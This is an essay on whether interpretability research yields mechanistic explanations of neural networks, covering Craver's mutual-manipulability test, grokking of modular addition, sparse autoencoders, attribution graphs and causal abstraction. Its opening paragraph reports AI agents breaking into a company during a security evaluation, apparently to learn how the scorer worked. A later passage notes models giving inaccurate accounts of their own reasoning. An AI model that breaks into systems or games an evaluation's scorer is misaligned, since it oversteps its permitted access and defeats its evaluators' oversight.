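In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considered a similar question of motive. OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. If that is right, guarding the answers more closely would not by itself remove the reason for such a break-in.

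## What is a mechanistic explanation, and does interpretability research supply one?

A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a network that do a task and shows how they work together. We would need one to settle whether GPT-4 decodes a cipher by counting letters or by remembering enciphered words.

### Parts that do something together

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a final one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, 2015). Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. This definition became a common starting point.

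Craver, Glennan and Povich use a roundworm as their example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. When something touches the worm's head, sensory neurons turn the pressure into an electrical signal, other neurons pass the signal on, and muscles contract so that the worm backs away. The neurons and muscles are the entities, and signalling and contracting are their activities. Their organisation matters too, because a worm with its neurons connected differently might not back away, whereas a pile of sand weighs the same however its grains are arranged.

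A mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour. Craver and his co-authors point out that a worm has no mechanism as such, only mechanisms for retreating and for the other things it does. A neuron may therefore belong to one of the worm's mechanisms and not to another, just as an attention head may help a language model complete sentences with the right name but contribute nothing to its arithmetic. Many later definitions leave out the word "regular" to include mechanisms that work only once or often fail.

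A mechanistic explanation describes what happens inside the thing it explains. Wesley Salmon contrasted such explanations with ones that cite earlier causes. For example, saying that a balloon expanded because the air around it got warmer is a good causal explanation, but it mentions no mechanism. A mechanistic explanation adds that the molecules inside the balloon moved faster and hit its walls harder.

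### How to tell whether a part belongs

Unplugging a computer stops it from adding, yet the power supply is not part of how it adds. In 2007 Craver proposed a test, which he called mutual manipulability, for telling the relevant parts from the rest. Something belongs to the mechanism for a system's behaviour if

- it is part of the system,
- changing what it does changes the system's behaviour, and
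- changing the system's behaviour changes what it does.

The power supply fails the last condition because giving the computer a different sum doesn't relevantly change the voltage. A cooling fan fails the second condition because slowing it a little doesn't alter the sum, even though the fan may speed up when the computer works hard.

Critics led by the philosopher Michael Baumgartner called the test incoherent. Craver had borrowed Woodward's notion of an intervention, which may affect an outcome only through the variable it sets. But the firing of the worm's neuron is part of its retreat, so nobody can change the retreat first and thereby cause a change in the firing.

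Craver and colleagues accept that parts and wholes do not cause each other, and they restate the test in terms of three events in order: an input, the part's activity, and an output. An experimenter touches the worm and checks that the neuron fires before the worm retreats. She then disables the neuron and checks that a touch no longer makes the worm retreat. Finally, she stimulates the neuron without a touch and checks that the worm retreats. If all three checks succeed, the neuron's firing lies causally between the touch and the retreat.

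They add that the activity must be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all the experiments. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes one of its touch neurons fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but brushing never will. The two results involve different rates of firing, so together they do not describe a mechanism.

The restated test suits neural networks well. An attention head has no fixed location on a chip, but the order of the calculation determines what comes between input and output. The matching requirement also gives a reason to distrust experiments that push an activation far beyond any value real text produces. However, the test is only a sufficient condition, so a part can fail it and still belong to the mechanism. The name movers in GPT-2 small are an example, because other heads largely compensate when they are removed.

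### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

An account can describe parts and activities that would produce a behaviour and still be wrong about how a given system produces it. Philosophers call this a how-possibly account. A how-actually account describes the system's actual mechanism, or comes close enough for the purpose. For example, one calculator could add by carrying digits and another by looking up every sum in a stored table. If they always give the same answers, those answers can't show which method each calculator uses.

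David Kaplan and Craver set out in 2011 what a neuroscience model must do to explain a mechanism. Its variables must correspond to the parts, activities, properties or organisation of the real system, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. An equation that only predicts outputs from inputs fails this requirement, however accurate it is. The model only has to convey something about what is inside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading the requirement as a demand for every detail, or as a claim that more detail always makes an explanation better.

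### A network that adds on a circle

The network that has come closest to meeting this standard only adds two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed prime *p*. If *p* is 7, for instance, 5 + 4 gives 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. This works like a clock with seven hours, on which four hours after five o'clock is two o'clock.

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on tasks like this one quickly learned their training examples but did badly on new ones. Long afterwards, the networks suddenly got the new ones right as well, which Power and colleagues called "grokking". Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, wanted to know what such a network had learned.

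The experiment used the prime 113 and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single layer of four attention heads followed by 512 units. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

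When they looked inside, they found waves. As the input numbers increased, activations throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals. Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network was doing the following:

1. It turns each number into positions on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, and the network represents that angle by its sine and cosine.
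2. It adds the angles for *a* and *b*. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, it uses the school identity cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*, and the matching one for sines.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly a weighted sum over the frequencies of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).
4. The answer with the highest score wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, so every term reaches 1 at once. This is easy to check for *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and *p* = 7, using the frequencies 1, 2 and 3 with equal weights:

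| Answer *c* | *a* + *b* − *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **7** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

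The network with *p* = 113 relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would beat its closest rivals by only a tiny margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, the wrong answer's total would be about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

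### The evidence for the circle

Regular waves could be a side effect of some other procedure, so Nanda and colleagues checked the individual steps. The weights leading from the 512 units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the whole.

They then examined what these weights read from the units. According to the identity in step 2, the two products should have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. For frequency 14 the largest terms were

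44.6 cos *wa* · cos *wb* − 43.6 sin *wa* · sin *wb*,

which is very nearly 44 cos *w*(*a* + *b*). Across the ten patterns, the predicted wave accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation.

The whole formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the error from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This suggests that the remaining 5 per cent is mostly noise, not another procedure that helps the network add.

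Finally, they removed the five frequencies, which reduced the network to guessing. In a separate test, they removed all the others, which made it slightly better. The account meets the restated version of Craver's test fairly well, since the waves change with the input and the output depends on them. It also meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because the quantity cos *w*(*a* + *b*) in the formula corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and the step from there to the scores corresponds to weights that anyone can inspect.

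The network's training illustrates why correct answers alone would not have been enough. Early on, the network had only memorised its training pairs, yet it already answered those pairs as well as it ever would. Nanda and colleagues measured, at successive points in training, how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. They found that the circular procedure had been growing gradually while the network still relied on what it had memorised. The sudden improvement came later, when weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters during training, removed the memorised answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to argue that such research can also help explain how networks learn.

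The results were broadly the same for networks with more layers, other primes and different amounts of training data. But researchers who changed the training settings have obtained quite different mechanisms for the same task, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). So the circle explains how these particular networks add, but other networks that add correctly need to be investigated separately.

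### Looking for parts in a language model

A language model does far more than compute remainders, and its individual units don't work well as the parts of a mechanistic explanation because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers suspect that models use superposition, representing more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a great many directions can be almost perpendicular, so the features interfere only slightly.

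A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions. It takes a list of activations *x*, computes a longer list of feature strengths *z*, and uses *z* to reconstruct *x*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*zᵢ*|,

where *x̂* is the reconstruction. The first term penalises mistakes in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, so that for any one input most of the *zᵢ* are zero. Researchers choose *λ* and the length of the list.

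*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes how Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small language model in 2023. They broke down a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, using 8 billion activations as training data. Some features responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were single units found the features considerably easier to interpret. In another test, one language model wrote a short description of each feature or unit, and a second model used the description to predict when it would be active. The predictions were better for features than for units.

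These tests show that people and language models can describe the features. But a network could contain a describable pattern that it never uses, as researchers found with probes. Bricken and colleagues therefore also activated features artificially, and reported that this changed the model's output in predictable ways.

### Attribution graphs

A mechanistic explanation needs both a list of parts, such as features, and an account of how they act on one another. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing these interactions. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from October 2024.

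The researchers do not trace the original model directly. They first build a replacement model out of more interpretable parts. The main steps are these:

1. They train a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the model's MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works through features that are mostly inactive. A feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of all later ones.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and copy its attention weights into the replacement. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLPs, they add the difference back as a correction.
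3. With the attention weights held fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, in which every earlier feature contributes its own strength times a connection weight. They draw each contribution as an arrow and delete the arrows that hardly affect the output. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

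The fourth step is necessary because the corrections guarantee that the replacement gives the same output as the original on that prompt, even if the features are useless. Without this step, a graph is therefore a how-possibly account, a description of how the model might produce its output. The researchers similarly treat their graphs as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms, which they then test by perturbing the model.

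Their best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Later features combine the two results into 95.

When asked how it had got the answer, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph contained no trace of it. The description shows why 95 is correct, but it is at best a how-possibly explanation of what the network did. The two differ probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by whatever means reduced its errors. Unlike the experiments with hidden hints, this case involves no embarrassing influence that a model might have been rewarded for leaving out.

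The method often fails. The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among the successes. Without the corrections, the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they show what information the heads moved but not why the heads attended where they did. Each graph covers a single prompt, and even short prompts took hours of human work to understand, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

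Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the method for models with public weights, so others can now check and extend the results.

### Do philosophers' mechanisms include networks?

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study large networks much as biologists study organisms. They think most work on explainable AI does too little of this because it develops a separate method for each purpose, such as LIME for checking a classifier or counterfactuals for advising an applicant. These methods can serve their purposes, but even many such results together would not show how a system works as a whole or what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

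Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. Putting the label "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important parts of a picture would have pointed to the label, but it would not have explained why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans luggage for weapons.

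The example supports their claim that looking inside can reveal a weakness that ordinary testing would miss. It is a weaker example of a complete mechanistic explanation, because it shows what some units respond to but little about how they lead to the classification. Their other case comes closer. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied the units that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They traced the connections back through five layers and found that simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and slight curves, which combine into detectors for curves. They also tested the units on artificial shapes with different colours and fillings, to rule out that the units merely recognised certain curved objects. One of the researchers then used the description to set the weights of an empty network by hand, and its curve detectors behaved much like the originals.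 The handmade copy shows only that such a mechanism can detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 contains one comes from the traced connections.

Rabiza considers an objection from stricter philosophers that a full mechanistic explanation is supposed to include the physical parts that produce the behavior being explained, but a neural network is a mathematical object. It usually runs as a long series of matrix multiplications, and no component of the chip corresponds to a particular unit. Rabiza replies that computing systems are a special kind of mechanism, whose parts have the function of manipulating digits according to rules, whatever they are made of. One can explain what a Turing machine computes by describing its tape and reading device, even if nobody builds it. He also allows that such an explanation leaves out structural details and so may count only as a mechanism sketch.

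His reply seems sufficient for most questions people ask about AI. If a model gives the same wrong answer on two different chips, the physics of either chip is unlikely to explain the mistake. Rabiza mentions exceptions in which the hardware matters, such as a self-driving car whose processor is too slow to recognise an obstacle in time.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) builds the philosophers' standards into its definition of mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Roughly, the explanations must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace how causes lead step by step to the output, and make claims that an experiment could refute. This definition excludes LIME's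 word scores and a model's own account of carrying the 1. Whether it includes attribution graphs depends mostly on the "ontic" condition. The features in a graph belong to the replacement model, so researchers have to show that something in the original model corresponds to them. Nanda and colleagues did not need this step for the network that adds on a circle, because they read the procedure off the original weights.

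Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that, roughly, people can understand the explanations that networks contain. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and consider it a precondition for the field's success. Nobody has proved it, and some critics think it is false.

### Too complex to take apart?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for mechanisms is based on a misunderstanding of large networks. They compare these networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour arises from a huge number of small interactions. In their view, a model that takes up many gigabytes is unlikely to reduce to an explanation that a person can grasp. They recommend starting with patterns that are spread across the whole network and correspond to recognisable concepts, rather than working upwards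 from small parts, which they consider a poor use of effort.

Kästner and Crook had already responded to a version of the complexity objection by arguing that nobody needs to examine all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 if the same patterns recur many times. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 involve about 50,000 parameters, yet researchers could summarise their procedure in a few sentences. Neuroscientists still don't understand the brain, but Kästner and Crook argue that AI researchers know every connection in their networks, can carry out any intervention exactly, and can design networks that are easier to study.

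In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) answer the charge of reductionism differently. Philosophers of biology have long held that mechanisms contain further mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be a simple activity in an account of how a worm retreats, and a phenomenon to be explained in an account of ion channels. Neither level is more real or more mechanistic than the other. On this view, a pattern spread over a whole network could be part of a mechanism if it passes the causal tests. The research that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend might then be mechanistic too, and their disagreement with the field would be about where to begin.

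This deals with the philosophical complaint but not the practical one. Whether large models contain enough repeated patterns to be understandable is an empirical question, and it hasn't been settled by a method that gives insight into a quarter of the prompts its inventors tried. Kästner and Crook hope that findings will carry over from one model to the next, partly because there may be few efficient ways to do a hard task. The varied mechanisms for modular addition don't refute this, since that task is easy, but they don't support it either.

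### More than one way to divide a network

Sparse autoencoders raise another difficulty, because the features they find depend on how many the experimenter allows. When Bricken and colleagues allowed 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. When they allowed about 4,000, three did: one responded to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encoded readable text. Researchers call this feature splitting. This dependence is awkward if mechanisms consist of real parts, since there is no agreed principle for choosing the number of features.

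Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists divide the same animal into organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. Researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. For example, a single base64 feature might be best for stopping a model from producing any base64, but studying how the model distinguishes encoded text from encoded numbers would require three features.

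That is convincing when the small features are subtypes of the large one, as sparrows and finches are kinds of bird. It is less convincing when two divisions cut across each other and lead to different predictions about the same intervention, because the experimenter's purposes can't make both predictions true. However useful a division is, it must still meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement, so a set of features that corresponds to nothing in the network's causal structure does not describe its mechanism.

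Dividing a network into parts poorly can also hide its mechanism. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime as well as to add, but when researchers looked for waves in the multiplying networks, they found nearly every frequency at once and no obvious procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which they had arranged the numbers. Every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder, on division by 7, of some power of 3. For example, 3⁵ leaves 5 and 3⁴ leaves 4. To multiply 5 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 9, and 3⁹ leaves 6, as does 5 × 4 = 20. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few frequencies are enough to describe the network, and it turns out to multiply by adding on a circle. The researchers could find the right order because mathematicians had understood this kind of multiplication for centuries. Nobody has a comparable theory of most of what a language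 model does, so it is hard to tell whether a complicated set of features reflects the model or the way someone has divided it.

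## How can a functional account be tested against a network's internals?

A functional analysis may propose that a language model first identifies the country Machu Picchu is in and then retrieves that country's currency. Researchers have to intervene on the model's activations to find out whether anything inside the model represents Peru and whether the answer depends on it.

Causal abstraction is a systematic way to test a functional account against a network's internals. Researchers write the account as a small structural causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result, and propose which part of the network corresponds to each variable. They then make corresponding changes to the small model and the network, and check whether the outputs agree. One can write any program or algorithm as a causal model, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out, so the method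 can test a wide range of functional accounts. Agreement supports a functional claim about the steps and a causal claim about what the output depends on. It also supports part of a mechanistic claim, because it locates the steps in the network.

### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two and then the third:

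*S* = *a* + *b*  
output = *S* + *c*

The hypothesis is that the network does the same, and that the activations at some location *L* carry *S*. Correct answers alone cannot show this, so an experimenter runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and saves the activations at *L*. She then runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replacing the activations at *L* with the saved ones. This is called an interchange intervention. In the small model, the same swap sets *S* to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves *c* at 3, so if the hypothesis is right, the network's output should change from 6 to 12.

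The experimenter uses ordinary activation patching on the network, but she has an algorithm that predicts the exact output for every pair of inputs, not just the direction in which the output should move.

Getting 12 would still not settle the matter, because this pair of inputs happens to be a poor test. If *L* carried *b* + *c*, the swap would set it to 11, and adding the 1 from the base input would also give 12. A different source input separates the two hypotheses:

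| What *L* carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

In the last row, a probe might still find *a* + *b* in *L*, but the swap shows that the network does not use it.

Experimenters therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

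accuracy = (pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the small model's) / (all pairs tried)

If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source inputs. For larger tasks, researchers test a random sample of pairs.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, give the general theory. Let *τ* translate a state of the network *N* into values for the variables of the algorithm *A*, and let *ω* translate interventions on *N* into interventions on *A*. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention *i* that has a translation,

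*τ*(state of *N* under *i*) = state of *A* under *ω*(*i*).

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so the theory also covers approximate abstraction. Interchange intervention accuracy is one measure of how close a network comes.

The translation can discard information by ignoring some of the network's activations, merging several into one variable, or merging several values of a variable into one. Geiger and colleagues connect the merging of values with an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would describe the target accurately but wrongly suggest that the shade mattered, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet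 target too.

The test can also count against a hypothesis. In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The hypothesis was that a network does this by comparing the sentences phrase by phrase and combining the results. A network based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was right 88 per cent of the time on new sentences, while an older type of network was right 46 per cent of the time. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT-based network partly followed the hypothesised procedure, but revealed no sign of it in the other network.

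### When no single unit carries the sum

The hypothesis about *S* could fail for a trivial reason. Suppose that the adding network has two units, *u* and *v*, with

*u* = 0.8*S* − 0.6*c*  
*v* = 0.6*S* + 0.8*c*  
output = 0.2*u* + 1.4*v*.

The output always equals *S* + *c*, so the network adds correctly. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives *u* = 0.6 and *v* = 4.2, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives *u* = 3.6 and *v* = 10.2. Swapping *u* alone changes the output from 6 to 6.6, swapping *v* alone changes it to 14.4, and swapping both changes it to 15. None of these is 12, the output that swapping *S* alone would give, so someone who looks only at whole units will conclude that the network doesn't use *S*.

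But the combination 0.8*u* + 0.6*v* always equals *S*, and −0.6*u* + 0.8*v* always equals *c*. If the experimenter sets the first combination to 9, keeps the second at 3 and converts back to *u* and *v*, she gets *u* = 5.4 and *v* = 7.8, and the output is 1.08 + 10.92 = 12. So the network does use *S*, which it encodes as a direction across the two units.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, make the same point with a network whose two units are rotated by 20 degrees. They introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for the right rotation automatically:

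1. The researchers choose a hypothesis and decide how many dimensions each of its variables may occupy.
2. They start with an arbitrary rotation of the network's activations.
3. For many pairs of base and source inputs, they rotate the activations, swap the chosen dimensions, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
4. They compare its output with what the algorithm predicts, and adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.

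The dimensions that belong to no variable keep their values from the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a separate subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The researchers swap in only values from real inputs, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that such interventions may be more natural for neural networks than arbitrary ones. But the mixture of old and new values can still be a state that no real input would produce.

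Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two tasks, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy on both. In one, a small network received four items and had to determine whether the first two and the last two either both matched or both differed. They found that the network computed each comparison before combining the results. In the other, a language model had to determine whether a sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "dog" in place of "mammal". One set of dimensions behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second.

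Closer inspection showed that these dimensions represented each word but had no separate representation of the relation between the two. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, which explains the perfect score. The comparisons in the first network could not be broken down into representations of the individual items compared. So a perfect score shows that an algorithm describes the network correctly at one level of detail, but a more detailed test may still change what we say the network represents.

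### How Alpaca checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues extended the search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. They prompted it to answer yes if an item's price fell within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

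They compared four hypotheses about what the model works out before it answers. Each of the four procedures would solve the task perfectly.

| Intermediate result | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
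| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits, as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca compares the price with each limit. The two successful hypotheses are compatible, since one only adds a second comparison to the other. The model seemed to complete the comparisons around layer 10 of 32, shortly after reading the price, and later to copy the results to the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer.

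The accuracy of 0.90 is higher than the 0.85 that the model achieves on the task. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap sometimes puts the model into a better state than it was in before. They also tested the second hypothesis on 1,000 examples that Alpaca had got wrong, and the accuracy was still 0.71. They suggest that the model uses the same procedure in these cases and narrowly misses the right answer. One could also suspect that the search found a rotation that helps to solve the task.

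Their best evidence against this suspicion comes from changing the task after fixing the rotation. They learned a rotation for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then used it for prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Accuracy was 0.94 on the first range, 0.95 on the second, and 0.83 when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". As a control, they ran the search on an untrained network of the same design. Its accuracy reached up to 0.69, about what always giving the more common answer would achieve, and fell to zero when they made the same kinds of changes to the task.

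The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are weaker evidence against the other two hypotheses than the high scores are for the successful ones, because the search could have missed a variable that the network represents in a more complicated way. The search also tests only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of.

### A map that does the work itself

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, which are linear, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, given a few conditions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still lead to every possible output, and the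 network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. They argue that these conditions are reasonable for the networks people use, though some networks violate them.

The adding network illustrates why this is possible. Suppose it computes *a* + *b* first, but someone wants to show that it computes *b* + *c* first. Each input produces a different pattern of activations, so she can define a map from each pattern to two coordinates, one for *b* + *c* and one for *a*. She then swaps the first coordinate, so that the base input (1, 2, 3) gets the value 11 from the source input (4, 5, 6). She can map the new coordinates back to any pattern of activations for which the network outputs 12. If she does this for every pair of inputs, the accuracy is perfect, but the map contains the additions that she attributes to the network.

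Sutter and colleagues then checked whether a computer could learn such maps in practice. They used the indirect-object task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. They matched this algorithm to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

With a non-linear map, accuracy was 100 per cent for untrained models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. In a separate experiment, a small untrained network reached more than 80 per cent on the task of comparing four items, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

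On the indirect-object task, by contrast, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model. As the model trained, the map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss anything that a network represents non-linearly, and there is evidence that networks represent some things this way. If they allow every map, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect match. There is no agreed principle for deciding which maps to allow between these extremes. The problem is familiar from probing, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network itself never computed. Many researchers had hoped that using interventions would avoid it.

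### Forty-five thousand accounts of one network

A network can have more than one account even without a complicated map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to list very many of the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

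Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and found 85 subsets of the network that still computed XOR perfectly after they removed everything else. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations consistent with the units' activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 different matches with perfect accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

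They call two such explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms, or locate the same algorithm in different places. Explanations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 do not count as different. The disagreement is therefore sharper than in feature splitting, where a large feature and the small ones may describe the same thing in more or less detail.

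When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

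A circuit passed the test if it could compute XOR by itself, which doesn't show that the full network relies on it, so several circuits can pass without being incompatible explanations of how the network computes XOR. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed a test of what the output depends on. Even so, XOR has only four inputs, apart from some random noise that the researchers added, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source. With so few pairs, a test can easily fail to distinguish two algorithms. A language model can receive an enormous variety of inputs, but nobody knows whether testing on them would leave a single algorithm. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

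### Choosing among the matches

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant variables linearly. Their results offer some support for this, since the linear maps improved as the model learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot make this a precise argument. They also found that a linear map sometimes reached a higher accuracy than the network had on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. The map behind Alpaca's 0.90 may have done so too. Restricting the maps helps even less with the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues looked for the algorithms directly in groups of units, without learning any transformation.

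Requiring maps to work on new inputs seems a better defence against those that merely store the right answers. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. Wu and colleagues' untrained network failed in a similar way. But the result depends on how new the inputs are, because the non-linear maps had done perfectly well on unseen sentences with familiar names. Researchers would therefore have to say in advance which changes an explanation should survive. For the price task, the hypothesis implies that checking a price against a lower limit should work in the same way whatever the limit is. XOR cannot be tested like this because it has no further inputs to try.

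Researchers can also accept several descriptions. Physicists can describe the same motion using forces, Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's equations, and they don't worry much about which description is the true one. Méloux and colleagues mention a case of this kind and allow that someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. But researchers who accept several descriptions need to know which are equivalent and which are rivals.

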